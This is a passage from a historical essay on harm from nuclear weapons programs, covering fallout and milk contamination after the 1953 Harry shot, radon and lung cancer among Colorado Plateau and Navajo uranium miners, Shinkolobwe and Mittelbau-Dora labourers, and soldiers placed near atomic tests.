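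The two hours people spent indoors accounted for only about 7 per cent of the lifetime external dose, assuming the fallout all arrived at 8.45 and decayed at the usual rate. Dunning later conceded that the order to stay indoors had not prevented much of that dose, though it did keep people from breathing in the dust or getting it on their skin. He put the lifetime external dose in St George at about 2.5 rads, roughly what people receive from natural sources in ten years. According to Bauman's *'Dirty Harry' Put Radiation Needle Off the Dial* (1990), Joseph Lyon, a University of Utah researcher, attributed about 80 per cent of the exposure in the surrounding county to that day and the following week.

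Two days after the shot, the safety staff decided to test the milk. Butrico tried and failed to reach the president of the local dairymen's association. He then decided this was just as well, because wild rumours might start if people learned that officials were collecting milk. He bought a quart in a shop instead.

Johnson, McClelland and Skillern (1953) reported the results that October in *Monitoring of Cow's Milk for Fresh Fission Products Following an Atomic Detonation*. No limit existed for fission products in milk, so they used an emergency drinking-water limit of t^−1.2 microcuries per litre, where t is the number of days since the explosion. On 21 May the limit was 0.405. The first St George sample, probably from cows milked on the evening of the shot, contained 0.459, 13 per cent over the limit. The other nine contaminated samples were below it. Johnson and colleagues still concluded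 that the milk was not in itself a hazard.

Their method probably missed much of the iodine as well. They boiled each sample dry in concentrated nitric acid, usually five or six times, which tends to drive iodine off as vapour. When they checked the procedure, they recovered over 96 per cent of the radioactivity, but the test solution came from a filter paper they had burned to ash, and the burning may have already removed the iodine. In 1963 Harold Knapp, an AEC scientist, estimated that some infants in Utah had received thyroid doses of more than 100 rads.

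### What officials said and what they knew

Some official statements were false. On the day of the Trinity test, the Army told newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded and that gas shells might make it necessary to move a few civilians. The lie gave officials an excuse if they had to evacuate anyone.

The AEC's first assurance to people in Nevada was close to false. In January 1951 it put up handbills stating that no danger was expected outside the bombing range. Five months earlier, scientists including Enrico Fermi had met at Los Alamos to discuss a test site in the United States. They accepted that people might receive "a little more radiation than medical authorities say is absolutely safe", though they thought the extra risk was small.

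The statements after Harry were more careful. *Atomic Fall Out (1953)*, an article in the local press two days after the shot, quotes the AEC as stating that "none of the fall-out levels reported" on the highway or in St George were hazardous. It compares this with the order to stay indoors and asks whether radiation builds up in the body. If "hazardous" meant likely to make people ill that week, the statement was true. When a mine operator reported that he and others had vomited after the fallout, Butrico correctly told him that readings of 40 to 60 milliroentgens an hour were far too low to cause radiation sickness. But readers could hardly have known that the AEC's statement covered only levels it had measured, and that it had not yet tested any milk.

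The statement also did not explain that cancer might appear years later. In a newspaper article quoted by Utah History to Go's *Nuclear Testing and the Downwinders*, Ralph Hafen, a University of Utah student from St George, warned that radiation damage often does not show for five or ten years, or even a generation. He also asked the AEC to explain why it had washed the cars.

The neglect of milk looks more like an honest error, at least at first. In 1953 the safety staff had no standard for milk and no laboratory method for testing it. The danger became widely known only in 1957, when a reactor fire at Windscale led British officials to throw away milk from the surrounding farms. But the staff also made their error harder to discover. Johnson and colleagues write that monitors asked few questions about milking times and individual producers because more questions would "alarm an already-worried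 community". They thought later events had proved this wise.

The AEC gave makers of photographic film advance information about fallout but gave nothing similar to ranchers and dairy farmers. In January 1951, radioactive snow from the first Nevada tests fell on Rochester, New York, where Kodak had its factories. After the film makers complained and raised the possibility of suing, the AEC agreed to give the industry confidential forecasts and maps of where fallout was likely to land, so that companies could protect their materials.

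The AEC shared fallout forecasts with film companies that could take it to court. This shows that it could predict where fallout was likely to land and could tell outsiders without compromising the tests. Critics have also treated the arrangement as proof that officials valued film above people. It does not prove that, because film can fog at radiation levels that officials sincerely believed were harmless to people.

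### Estimates of the harm

Most health research on people near the test site has focused on leukaemia and thyroid disease. In 1979 Lyon and his colleagues compared childhood leukaemia deaths in Utah's high-fallout counties between children who had lived through the testing years and those who had grown up earlier or later. The death rate was 2.44 times as high in the exposed group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.18 to 5.03). The comparison group is the study's weak point because its rate was oddly low, at about half the national average. The exposed children's rate was only slightly above that average.

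Walter Stevens and his colleagues used a stronger design in 1990. They estimated a bone-marrow dose for each of 1,177 people who had died of leukaemia and 5,330 who had died of other causes. Across the whole group, the link between dose and leukaemia was weak and could have been due to chance. The link was much stronger for acute leukaemia in people who were under 20 when exposed and died before 1964. In that subgroup, those with the highest doses had nearly eight times the risk, but the confidence interval ran from about 2 to 32.

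Richard Kerber and his colleagues (1993) studied thyroid disease in 2,473 people who had been schoolchildren in Utah, Nevada and Arizona, estimating each person's dose partly from how much milk they drank and where it came from. They found 19 thyroid tumours, including benign ones, and attributed between 1 and 12 of them to fallout. The 169 people with doses above 0.4 gray had 3.4 times the risk of tumours. The increase in risk with dose was not statistically significant for cancers alone.

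Congress did not order a national estimate of fallout exposure until 1983, according to the National Academies' *Exposure of the American Population to Radioactive Fallout from Nuclear Weapons Tests*, and the National Cancer Institute published it in 1997. The institute calculated that the Nevada tests had released 150 million curies of iodine-131 and given Americans an average thyroid dose of about 2 rads, and young children several times that. A 1999 review, quoted in the Duluth Reader (2018), estimated that over the lifetimes of those exposed, the fallout would cause between 11,300 and 212,000 cases of thyroid cancer, which most patients survive.

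The institute's 2020 study of Trinity projected up to about 1,000 extra cancers in New Mexico, possibly more than half of them in the thyroid. In the five worst-affected counties, the test may have caused between 17 and 58 per cent of all thyroid cancers among those exposed. The reconstruction by Philippe and colleagues maps where fallout landed but does not estimate doses or deaths. For Nevada tests on towers, their model was within a factor of two of the institute's figures in 59 per cent of county comparisons. The match was slightly better for bombs that exploded in the air, but only after Philippe and colleagues adjusted the assumed particle sizes to fit the institute's data.

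By far the highest estimate of the death toll comes from *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy* (2017), by the economist Meyers. The paper compares fallout in each county each year with death records to see whether mortality rose where and when fallout did. An earlier draft put the total at 330,000 to 441,000 deaths between 1951 and 1973, which Meyers called a back-of-the-envelope figure. Another version gave 395,000 to 695,000.

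| Estimate | Fallout covered | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 review | Iodine-131 from Nevada | Thyroid cancer cases, United States | 11,300 to 212,000 |
| Government draft reviewed in 2003 | American and foreign tests | Deaths, United States | about 11,000 |
| National Cancer Institute, 2020 | Trinity | Cancer cases, New Mexico | about 290 to 1,000 |
| Meyers, early 2017 | Nevada tests, 1951–58 | Deaths from all causes, United States | 330,000 to 441,000 |

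The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Quartz's *US nuclear tests killed far more civilians than we knew* (2017) reported that the tests had killed 7 to 14 times as many people as previously thought, and gave an earlier estimate of 49,000 cancer deaths. But 49,000 was the central estimate of thyroid cancer cases. Multiplying it by 7 and 14 gives 343,000 and 686,000, close to the range of Meyers's totals, so the article seems to have compared deaths with illnesses.

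The larger difference is in method. The government draft, which the National Academies (2003) reviewed, started from doses. An average dose of about 1 millisievert across 200 million people, at the usual 5 per cent risk of fatal cancer per sievert, gives 10,000 deaths. Radiation would have to be about forty times as deadly as usually estimated for the same doses to cause 400,000 deaths. Meyers does not assume a particular risk per unit of dose, so his approach could detect effects that the standard calculation leaves out, such as deaths from causes other than cancer.

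His method could also be picking up effects of something other than radiation. Fallout was heavier where it rained, and the large test series of 1957 coincided with an influenza pandemic. He reports an immediate rise in deaths, which is hard to reconcile with cancers that take years to develop. His totals are best treated as a reason for further research. The dose-based estimates are more plausible, though they are very uncertain and cannot be used to identify individual victims.

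### Reassurance and the test schedule

Officials worried about public alarm partly because it could stop the tests. In 1953 Zuckert warned his colleagues that, given the public's mood, a single unforeseen incident might end testing in the United States. The sheep deaths that spring had added to the unease. Butrico recommended sending teams to explain radiation to local groups, since most residents did not know about the precautions that protected them. The AEC followed with films and booklets. In one from 1955, the test manager praised people near the site for accepting the risk "without fuss, without alarm, and without panic". When the commissioners discussed that February whether fallout should limit the new test series, Thomas Murray said, "We must not let anything interfere with this series of tests."

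It is hard to know how much the reassurances contributed to residents' calm. Many residents were patriotic, trusted the government and might have accepted a known risk. But they could not weigh a risk they had not heard about, or ask for a delay or temporary relocation. The assurances also made precautions awkward for the AEC. Putting St George's cows on stored feed for a few weeks would have been fairly cheap, but officials would have had to tell the dairymen why, days after announcing that there was no hazard.

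Utah officials later showed that steps to protect people from fallout in milk were feasible. When iodine-131 rose in Salt Lake City's milk in July 1962, state and city health authorities met with the dairy industry. Dunning reports that 285 of the area's 759 producers switched their cows to dry feed and another 211 sent their milk to be made into other products. Together, these 496 producers supplied about two-thirds of the area's milk. The Federal Radiation Council, which set the national guidelines, criticised the action as premature.

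Nobody took such steps in 1953. The AEC fired its next bomb, Grable, at 8.30 in the morning on 25 May, six days after Harry. The laboratory first measured St George's milk at ten o'clock that day.

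## Uranium miners, weapons workers and forced labourers

Officials knew far more about the danger in uranium mines than about iodine in milk. When the United States began mining uranium on a large scale in the late 1940s, doctors had been describing lung cancer among miners in central Europe for nearly seventy years, and two governments there had agreed to compensate the victims.

### What radon does to the lungs

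Uranium decays through a chain of radioactive elements, including radon, a gas that seeps out of the rock into the air of a mine. Miners exhale most of the radon they inhale, but radon has a half-life of about four days and decays into radioactive polonium, bismuth and lead. These solids cling to dust, which settles in the airways, where the polonium emits alpha particles. An alpha particle travels less than a tenth of a millimetre through tissue, far enough to damage the cells lining the airways, where many lung cancers start.

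Ventilation dilutes the radon with fresh air and carries it out before much of it has decayed. Regulators came to measure the hazard in working levels. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Radiation standards for mining* (1969) defines one working level as any mixture of decay products in a litre of air that will eventually release 130,000 million electron volts of alpha energy. A miner who spends 170 hours, about a month's work, in air at one working level accumulates one working level month (WLM).

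The early cases came from the Erzgebirge, a mountain range between Germany and what is now the Czech Republic. According to *The Uranium Miners*, a chapter of the 1995 report by the US Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), two researchers identified the miners' lung disease as cancer in 1879 and reported that it killed about three-quarters of them. By 1932 both Germany and Czechoslovakia treated it as an occupational disease that qualified for compensation.

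Wilhelm Hueper, of the US National Cancer Institute, reviewed this literature in English in 1942 and argued that radon was causing the miners' lung cancers. He ruled out causes outside work because only the miners had extra cases, and ruled out the other substances in the mines because they had not caused lung cancer in other trades. His colleague Egon Lorenz suspected other contaminants or an inherited weakness, and pointed out that the dose to the lungs seemed too small to cause cancer. The dose objection was fair until 1951, when William Bale and John Harley calculated the radiation from decay products lodged in the lung, which raised the estimated dose 76-fold.

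*A Sociological Analysis of the Reduction of Hazardous Radiation in Uranium Mines* (Pearson, 1975) cites journal reports that Czechoslovak mines had controlled airborne radioactivity with ventilation in the early 1930s.

### A clause in the purchase contracts

In 1948 the AEC guaranteed a price for all uranium ore mined in the United States. Prospectors and companies opened hundreds of mines on the Colorado Plateau, around where Arizona, Colorado, New Mexico and Utah meet, and several thousand men, many of them Navajo, worked in them. George Tutt, a Navajo miner quoted in *Once Upon a Mine*, remembered feeling lucky because he could walk to the mine while the railroad jobs were as far away as Denver, but nobody told him that the work might harm him later.

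Merril Eisenbud had just joined the AEC's New York office, which bought the ore, to set up a health laboratory. He and Bernard Wolf, a radiologist, reported on the hazards in the mines. Eisenbud and the office recommended writing health protection into the contracts with mine operators. The AEC's medical and raw materials divisions rejected the idea, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act gave the agency no authority over health and safety in mines.

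The legal argument had some merit, since the Act's licensing powers covered uranium only after it had left the ground. But a buyer can put a condition in a contract without having the power to regulate the industry. The New York office held that if it bought uranium, it would control the radon. The AEC then moved uranium purchasing to a new section in Washington. Eisenbud recalled that the office's director and many of its staff resigned over the move, some because they saw it as a way to keep the agency out of miners' health. ACHRE relies on Eisenbud's account for this, and he was not a neutral source.

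A. E. Gorman, an AEC sanitary engineer, also thought a contract clause would work. In a May 1949 memo, he wrote that Colorado could not follow up the hazards if it had only two inspectors for all the mines in the state. He thought the AEC had a moral responsibility as the main buyer and suggested a clause even if it raised the price. He doubted that it would seriously affect production.

### The agreement not to warn the miners

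The US Public Health Service began measuring radon in the mines in 1949. Duncan Holaday, the engineer who ran the study, surveyed four mines on the Navajo reservation and reported in February 1950 that the results were "beyond all expectations". He called for controls as soon as possible.

On 25 January 1951 officials of the Public Health Service and the AEC met to discuss the measurements. The Service's staff explained that the radon was probably concentrated enough to injure miners and that ventilation could fix it. The accepted limit in factories was 10 picocuries of radon per litre of air, and the mines had 10 to 1,000 times as much. The group agreed that operators should reduce the levels as far as good ventilation allowed, but thought it "unrealistic" to set a number. It also recommended more research.

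This comes close to the kind of evidence that can reveal a low cost share. Policymakers accepted air for miners that was many times over the limit for plants, laboratories and offices. They also knew of a cheap remedy, ventilation. According to Pearson, a 1958 French study put the cost of adequate ventilation at about 1 per cent of a mine's operating expenses. The best evidence on the other side is a remark by Colorado's deputy commissioner of mines, who reportedly said in 1960 that 98 per cent of the mines would have to stop work under a limit proposed five years earlier. His remark and the French estimate could both be true. Almost every mine may have been over the limit at the time, and the smallest may have struggled to pay for fans, but this doesn't show that most could not have complied.

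Federal officials couldn't enter privately owned mines without the owners' permission. To get it, the Public Health Service promised orally not to tell the miners what it found. Its doctors then examined the same men periodically for more than twenty years. Holaday testified in 1983 that "you knew perfectly well you were not doing the correct thing". He also said such promises were routine in industrial surveys. The defence of this promise is that there would have been no study without it. Some ACHRE members thought the Service should have refused the condition, while others thought it should have accepted and then warned the miners anyway.

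It is less clear whether officials stayed silent to protect uranium production. The judge in *Begay v. United States*, a suit that miners later brought and lost, found that the Service had feared miners would quit if warned. But Holaday denied that anyone had ever told him to hold back for national security reasons, and ACHRE found no record of officials citing national security as a reason not to ventilate the mines.

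Officials were also reluctant to let others speak. In 1952, at the request of Shields Warren of the AEC, the director of the National Cancer Institute ordered Hueper to cut the European lung cancer figures from a talk to Colorado doctors. Hueper declined to attend. That June the Public Health Service announced that it had found "no evidence of health damage from radioactivity". The statement was accurate but weak evidence of safety, since most of the men had been underground for only a few years. The first written federal warning that ACHRE could find was a pamphlet from late 1959, which mentioned lung cancer but gave no idea how likely it was.

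### The first enforceable limits

In January 1956, an AEC official told an advisory committee that the agency meant to "sit tight" while the states acted. Eisenbud, arguing the miners' case again, replied that the industry existed only because the government needed uranium. If the price didn't cover ventilation, he said, "we will have to change the price".

The states moved slowly. New Mexico began enforcing a limit in 1958, but Colorado and Utah did not seriously enforce one until the 1960s. In October 1958 the surgeon general estimated that about 1,500 men were working in some 300 mines with little or no control of the hazard. The AEC's lawyer again advised that the agency could not regulate mines, but in 1959 it asked the federal Bureau of Mines to inspect the mines that it owned and leased out, and it temporarily closed sections that failed. Within ten months radon levels in those mines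 had fallen dramatically, which suggests that enforcement was what had been missing. Pearson reached the same conclusion from the records of more than 500 Colorado mines, where radiation fell most after inspections backed by penalties.

By 1960 the Public Health Service could show the governors of the mining states that white miners were dying of lung cancer at more than four times the expected rate. A federal limit for privately owned mines took another seven years. *Tragedy in the Uranium Mines* (MacLaury, 1998) traces the change to 9 March 1967, when Secretary of Labor Willard Wirtz read in the *Washington Post* about a uranium miner dying of lung cancer. Wirtz learned that a 1936 law on government contracts had given his department power over the mines from the start.

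On 4 May the council that advised on radiation limits split 3 to 3 over a ceiling of 4 WLM a year. The next day Wirtz announced a rule he had already prepared, which set the limit at 0.3 working levels, or 3.6 WLM a year. Mine operators had argued that 36 WLM a year was feasible. Congressman Chet Holifield, of the committee that oversaw atomic energy, attacked Wirtz for acting alone, and a senator warned of the danger to the uranium supply. Wirtz answered that nobody had suggested there would be a shortage and that the secretary of defense supported him. ACHRE dates the standard to 1967, but Pearson shows that after further delays the strict limit took effect only on 1 July 1971. Within months the Bureau of Mines ruled that mines could obtain exemptions.

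### Why beryllium was different

The AEC had shown in 1948 that it could act quickly on beryllium, a light metal used in bombs. Beryllium dust can cause severe lung disease, and that year newspapers reported poisonings at plants in Massachusetts and Ohio, including the deaths of five people who merely lived near a plant in Lorain, Ohio. In June the AEC set a tentative limit for beryllium in air. The AEC's medical division objected to enforcing health standards on contractors and wanted to leave the matter to the states, as it did with uranium, but the New York office enforced the limit anyway.

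The beryllium and uranium cases are useful to compare because the same agency was the main buyer of both materials, its legal authority was doubtful in both cases, and scientists understood neither disease well. ACHRE attributes the different outcomes to timing and publicity. Beryllium disease appeared soon after exposure and newspapers reported it, while uranium miners did not begin to die of lung cancer for more than a decade.

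The publicity part of this explanation is well supported. The AEC itself cited press coverage when it set the beryllium limit, and a newspaper story prompted Wirtz to act within two months, after the 1960 statistics had led to no federal rule in seven years. Those seven years also weaken the other part of the explanation. If the delay before cancers appeared had been the main obstacle, the federal government should have acted once they did. European miners had already died of these cancers, and an official in 1951 could have learned from Hueper's work what to expect in 1965.

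ACHRE also overstates the contrast in speed. Acute beryllium disease can appear within weeks, but the chronic form may take years. ACHRE's statement that nobody fell ill after the limits came in can't be right for the long run, because doctors diagnosed chronic beryllium disease in dozens of workers at Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado, in the 1980s and 1990s.

Other differences probably mattered too. A handful of plants processed beryllium for the AEC, while hundreds of small, often short-lived mines dug uranium. The military needed far more uranium, and Pearson attributes the delay partly to this demand, as well as to the invisibility of the hazard and the instability of the early industry. ACHRE also notes, without giving it much weight, that the AEC's New York office was willing to enforce limits on both materials, but the AEC took only uranium purchasing away from it. Publicity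 may explain why nobody overruled the office on beryllium, but it is hard to be sure from two cases.

### What happened to the miners

The Public Health Service's study eventually covered 4,137 men who had worked underground for at least a month and had a medical examination between 1950 and 1960. *Updated cancer mortality among uranium miners on the Colorado Plateau* (Schubauer-Berigan, Bertke and colleagues, 2025) follows them to the end of 2016, by which time about nine in ten had died. Lung cancer had killed 695 of them, 4.55 times as many as expected from rates in the surrounding population (95 per cent confidence interval 4.21 to 4.90), which implies about 540 extra deaths. The men's average exposure was 806 working level months (WLM), about what a miner would accumulate in 200 years at a limit of 4 WLM a year.

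Radon did not cause all of those extra deaths. More than four-fifths of the white miners smoked or had smoked, so they would probably have had more lung cancer than their neighbours even without radon. Comparing miners with different radon exposures gives better evidence of radon's effect, because smoking had almost no correlation with exposure within the study.

Few Navajo uranium miners smoked heavily, so their deaths help to separate the effect of radon from that of smoking. In *Mortality among Navajo Uranium Miners*, Roscoe, Deddens and colleagues (1995) followed 757 men, nearly all of them Navajo, from 1960 to 1990. Fewer than 3 per cent smoked a pack a day or more, and 59 per cent had never smoked. There were 34 deaths from lung cancer against 10.2 expected, and nearly all the deaths were among the men with the highest exposures. *Radon exposure and lung cancer*, a review, reports the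 same rise in lung cancer with exposure among miners of all races who had never smoked.

| Exposure, WLM | Navajo lung cancer deaths, 1960–90 | Expected | Never-smokers of all races, 1960–2005: deaths as a multiple of expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 120 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.25 |
| 120 to 400 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.87 |
| 400 to 1,000 | 10 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 or more | 21 | 2.9 | 6.3 |

The expected numbers come from whole populations, including smokers, so one would expect never-smokers to fall below them. The low figures in the first rows therefore don't mean that a little radon is good for people, and the Navajo excess is probably an underestimate.

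By 2005, lung cancer had killed 549 white uranium miners, 4.96 times the expected number, and 63 American Indian miners, 3.18 times the expected number (Schubauer-Berigan, Daniels and Pinkerton, 2009, *Radon Exposure and Mortality Among White and American Indian Uranium Miners*). Smoking accounts for much of the difference between the two groups, as men who had never smoked died of lung cancer at almost the same rate in both.

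Radon and smoking together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects but less than the product. The data suggest that the combined effect is closer to the product at lower exposures. Suppose radon alone tripled a miner's risk and smoking alone raised it tenfold. A miner who smoked would then have 12 times the normal risk if the extra risks were added, and 30 times if the two effects multiplied.

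Low smoking rates may also have hidden the harm to the Navajo miners at first. Early analyses found no clear excess among American Indians, and the 1964 report on the miners suggested that companies had hired only healthy Indian workers and sent sick ones home. Schubauer-Berigan and colleagues think a more likely reason is that radon cancers peak later in people who smoke little. In the Navajo study, the men who died of lung cancer died an average of 26.7 years after first exposure, with a range of 12.5 to 44.7 years. The study did not count deaths before 1960, which would have lowered the average, but the figure still suggests that the delay for these men was often longer than the ten to twenty years usually quoted.

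Of the 94 Navajo men who developed lung cancer over a 25-year period, 63 had been uranium miners. The disease was otherwise rare among the Navajo. The work also left Navajo miners with more dust disease and tuberculosis than expected.

### Workers in the weapons plants

Workers in the plants that turned uranium into bombs wore badges that recorded their radiation dose, and their employers were supposed to keep doses within set limits. Researchers have found correspondingly less harm among them, and it is harder to measure. Reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb and much of the later arsenal. In 1977 Thomas Mancuso, Alice Stewart and George Kneale reported that low doses there were causing cancers, and other researchers disputed their methods for years.

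In 2023 David Richardson and colleagues published a larger study, of nearly 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, including workers at Hanford. The death rate from solid cancers rose by about 52 per cent per gray (90 per cent confidence interval 27 to 77). But the average worker had received only about 0.02 gray, which implies an increase of roughly 1 per cent. That is far below Hansson's 10 per cent threshold for reliable detection, so a study of one plant could easily miss it. Employed people also tend to be healthier than the general population, so simple comparisons with the public understate the risk.

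Workers inhaled plutonium in addition to receiving external radiation doses. At Rocky Flats, Brown and colleagues (2004) found more lung cancer among workers with high lung doses, but the risk did not rise steadily with dose. The link between plutonium and lung cancer is much clearer at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium plant, where early workers inhaled far more.

### Shinkolobwe

About two-thirds of the uranium for the wartime American bomb project came from Shinkolobwe, a mine in the Katanga province of the Belgian Congo. The Belgian company Union Minière owned the mine, and Congolese men dug the ore, sorted it by hand and packed it for shipment. The richest ore was as much as 65 per cent uranium oxide, while ore on the Colorado Plateau typically contained a few tenths of 1 per cent.

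These men were far from free workers, though they were not slaves. They were paid, and many lived with their families in company housing, but colonial law made it a crime to break a labour contract, and Africans had no legal right to form unions during the war. When Union Minière's African workers struck for higher pay in December 1941, soldiers fired on a crowd in Elisabethville, the provincial capital, killing dozens. The strike concerned the company's mines in general, not radiation, which the workers had probably never heard of.

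The number of miners who fell ill is unknown. No cohort study of them appears to exist, and one would be nearly impossible now without dose records. The American death rates would be a poor guide because part of Shinkolobwe was an open pit, where radon disperses, and ore that rich would have given the men who handled it an unusually large dose of gamma rays. The Americans and Belgians also kept the mine's role secret, so outside doctors had little reason to look for illness among the miners.

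### Mittelbau-Dora

Germany's V-2 program used forced labour. In April 1943 Arthur Rudolph, an engineer at the Peenemünde rocket centre, visited an aircraft factory that used concentration-camp prisoners and recommended doing the same. After British bombers hit Peenemünde that August, the SS began moving prisoners to tunnels near Nordhausen, in central Germany, to build an underground factory. The camp there became known as Dora and later became the centre of the Mittelbau complex.

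For the first months, the prisoners lived in the tunnels they were enlarging, with hardly any water or sanitation. Between October 1943 and March 1944, the camp recorded nearly 2,900 deaths, and the SS sent away another 3,000 men who were too sick to work, most of whom soon died. The SS hired the prisoners out to the factory by the day and replaced those who died, so the managers lost very little when a prisoner died early. Conditions improved somewhat in the spring of 1944, when the prisoners moved to barracks above ground. By then the work had shifted from digging to assembly, and trained men were harder to replace. In the inequality's terms, the managers' cost share may have risen slightly above zero once deaths slowed production, without anyone caring more about the prisoners.

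The engineers knew they were using forced labour. Wernher von Braun, the program's technical director, visited the tunnels, and in a letter of August 1944 described going to the Buchenwald camp to pick out skilled prisoners. Guards hanged prisoners they accused of sabotage, some from a crane in the factory.

The V-2 appears to have killed more people in its manufacture than in its use. About 60,000 prisoners passed through the Mittelbau camps and about 20,000 of them died, but many of those were building other weapons, digging other tunnels or on forced marches as the camps emptied in April 1945. The historian Michael Neufeld attributes about half of the deaths, some 10,000, to the V-2. He estimates that the missiles killed about 5,000 people, mostly in London and Antwerp. Other estimates run as high as 9,000, which is still slightly below his figure for the prisoners. Germany fired a little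 over 3,000 V-2s, so on Neufeld's figures about three prisoners died for every missile launched, and each missile killed one or two people on average.

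## Soldiers placed in weapons tests

Soldiers were in a different position from miners and camp prisoners. They could not refuse an order, but their commanders had good reason to keep them fit, and what they learned at a test might save their lives in a later war. More than 200,000 American servicemen and about 22,000 British ones took part in nuclear tests. Others went through chemical weapons trials, where the injuries were more immediate.

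### Training, morale and consent

After the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in 1949, American commanders expected that their troops might have to fight on a nuclear battlefield. The Defense Department's *Radiological Warfare*, part of a review of its own radiation research, describes what they hoped to learn at the tests. Troops practised attacking towards the site of an explosion, while engineers dug trenches and parked vehicles nearby to see what survived. Psychologists checked whether soldiers had understood their briefings. Aircrews flew through mushroom clouds, partly to find out how much radioactive dust they would inhale. The dose rate in the clouds sometimes reached 1,800 rads an hour.

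Commanders also wanted to make soldiers less afraid of radiation. The Los Angeles Times' *Brass Wanted to 'Erase' Soldiers' Fear of Radiation* (1995) quotes declassified papers in which officials called the exercises "an emotional vaccination". In a briefing paper of 27 February 1953, they said the purpose was to rid the troops of "folklore and superstition" about atomic explosions. Some of the fear was exaggerated, since a bomb that explodes high in the air leaves little radiation on the ground. But officers trying to reassure soldiers had little reason to dwell on cancer. At a Defense Department medical meeting in 1950, one participant said that because so many men would die in combat anyway, cancer 20 years later was "just of no significance to us".

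The day before that briefing paper, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson had signed a secret memorandum requiring written consent from human subjects of research on atomic, biological or chemical warfare. The memorandum did not cover training, which a commander could order men to attend.

ACHRE's *The Bomb Tests*, a chapter of the committee's 1995 report, identifies six activities at the tests that would now count as research on human subjects: psychological studies, the officer volunteer program, flash blindness experiments, trials of protective clothing, flights through the mushroom clouds, and sampling of men's body fluids. Officials at the time clearly treated only the officer volunteer program and the flash blindness experiments as human research. In the flash blindness experiments, men whose eyes had adapted to the dark looked at the flash for about as long as it takes to blink.

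The six activities involved at most 3,000 people, and ACHRE thought most of these people faced no more danger than the other troops. The Defense Department stresses that ACHRE did not consider the tests themselves human experiments. That is fair, since the tests' main purpose was to develop weapons, but it doesn't address the complaint that soldiers had no chance to weigh the risk and decline.

### How the troops moved closer

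At least 40,000 men took part in the Desert Rock exercises, which the Army ran at the Nevada test site from 1951 to 1957. In the first exercise, the troops stayed seven miles from the explosion, the closest the Atomic Energy Commission allowed its own staff to be. Early in 1952, the Defense Department asked to place troops 7,000 yards away, about four miles.

Shields Warren, the AEC's director of biology and medicine, objected to placing troops closer than seven miles in his memo *Draft Staff Paper on Troop Participation in Operation Tumbler-Snapper*. He accepted that it was not his division's job to set standards for the armed forces, but argued that the AEC was responsible for the site "both in fact and in the public mind". The first reason he listed for the seven-mile distance was the site's value to the testing program, presumably because an accident might have closed it. ACHRE describes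 this as a safety objection, but he seems to have been protecting his agency as well, which in this case would also have protected the soldiers. Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, nevertheless told the Defense Department that the commission would not object to 7,000 yards if the troops took proper precautions.

That December, a study for the Defense Department recommended letting soldiers receive more radiation than AEC staff because soldiers would be exposed "very infrequently". The department offered to take full responsibility for the troops' safety. The AEC agreed to this for the manoeuvre areas, though it warned that exceeding its own limits might make an operation hazardous. It asked for the Army's safety plan so that it would know by how much the Army was exceeding those limits. For the spring of 1953, the Defense Department set a limit of 6 roentgens for the whole series, while the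 AEC's standard for its own workers was 3 roentgens in 13 weeks.

The Defense Department had a reasonable argument about total dose. A worker who received the full AEC allowance all year would get 12 roentgens, twice the soldier's limit. That limit was also far below what Brigadier General James Cooney had recommended, which was 100 roentgens in a single exposure. But the agreement let the organisation that wanted the exercise decide how much radiation its own men could safely receive. Military doctors could sometimes refuse a proposal, as in 1952, when the Navy considered spraying radioactive material on ships to make training more realistic. Its Bureau of Medicine refused because sailors might have taken the material into their bodies.

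By 1953 most of the troops were watching from trenches 3,660 metres, a little over two miles, from the explosion. According to *Operation UPSHOT-KNOTHOLE, 1953* (Ponton, Massie and colleagues, 1982), the official history of that spring's tests, the wind shifted at three of the explosions with large troop exercises. At shot Badger it blew the stem of the cloud over some of the trenches. A battalion of Marines had advanced less than 460 metres when their dosimeters passed 3 roentgens and they were ordered to stop. By the time they left the trenches, some had exceeded the 6-roentgen limit, with badge readings as high as 7.1.

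Dose limits offer little protection once a bomb has gone off and the wind has changed. The monitors did turn the battalion back, and a dose of 7.1 roentgens does not make anyone ill at the time. But Thomas Shipman, head of health at the Los Alamos laboratory, complained in 1956 that a commander could excuse overexposures "by a stroke of the pen".

### The officer volunteers

Small groups of officers trained in nuclear weapons effects volunteered to go closer. They calculated the explosion's expected effects and the minimum safe distance, then watched from there. Nine occupied a trench 2,300 metres from shot Nancy. Twelve at Badger and eight at Simon were 1,830 metres away, half the distance of the ordinary troops. The Defense Department allowed them 10 roentgens per test and stated that it did not intend the exposures to cause any injury.

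These volunteers came closer to giving informed consent than anyone else in the trenches, but their calculations depended on the bomb's yield being as expected. Simon yielded 43 kilotons, significantly more than its designers had expected. Seconds after the explosion, one of the volunteers measured 100 roentgens an hour, which fell to between 20 and 25 within a minute. According to a declassified memo cited by ACHRE, the volunteers' film badges that spring showed an average of 14 roentgens, and the true dose, including neutrons, was probably 24 rem. At ACHRE's estimate of about 8 fatal cancers per 10,000 people for each rem, 24 rem adds roughly two percentage points to a man's lifetime risk of fatal cancer.

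The Army repeated the program in 1955. *13 Volunteers at Atom Test*, a newspaper report from that April, describes twelve officers and a civilian instructor preparing a trench less than a mile and a half from a planned 40-kiloton explosion. These men had volunteered for a program meant to find out how close soldiers could safely be, so they were hardly typical, and their example doesn't show that people who understood the danger were generally less cautious about it.

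### British, Soviet and French troops

Most British servicemen were much further from the explosions. Shute's *British army's atomic bomb guinea pigs still fighting for justice* describes John Morris, an 18-year-old conscript who thought he was going to Christmas Island to help build a runway. He watched one hydrogen bomb from about 20 miles away, wearing shorts, with his back to the explosion and a cloth over his eyes. Almost no radiation from the explosion itself travels that far through air, so any significant dose would have come from fallout. This is why veterans and the Ministry of Defence have argued for decades about whether it rained on the island after the tests.

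At Maralinga, Australia, in 1956, more than 200 British and Commonwealth officers watched an explosion from about five miles away and then toured the damage. Others marched and crawled across contaminated ground in various kinds of clothing. When the records came to light in 2001, Britain's Ministry of Defence said it had been testing the clothes, not the men. The US Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments counted similar American trials as human research. Veterans also cite a 1953 British planning paper on the Army's need to learn the effects of explosions on "equipment, stores and men". The wording is consistent with their suspicion that they were test subjects, but planners could also have meant to estimate the effects on men from instruments and dummies.

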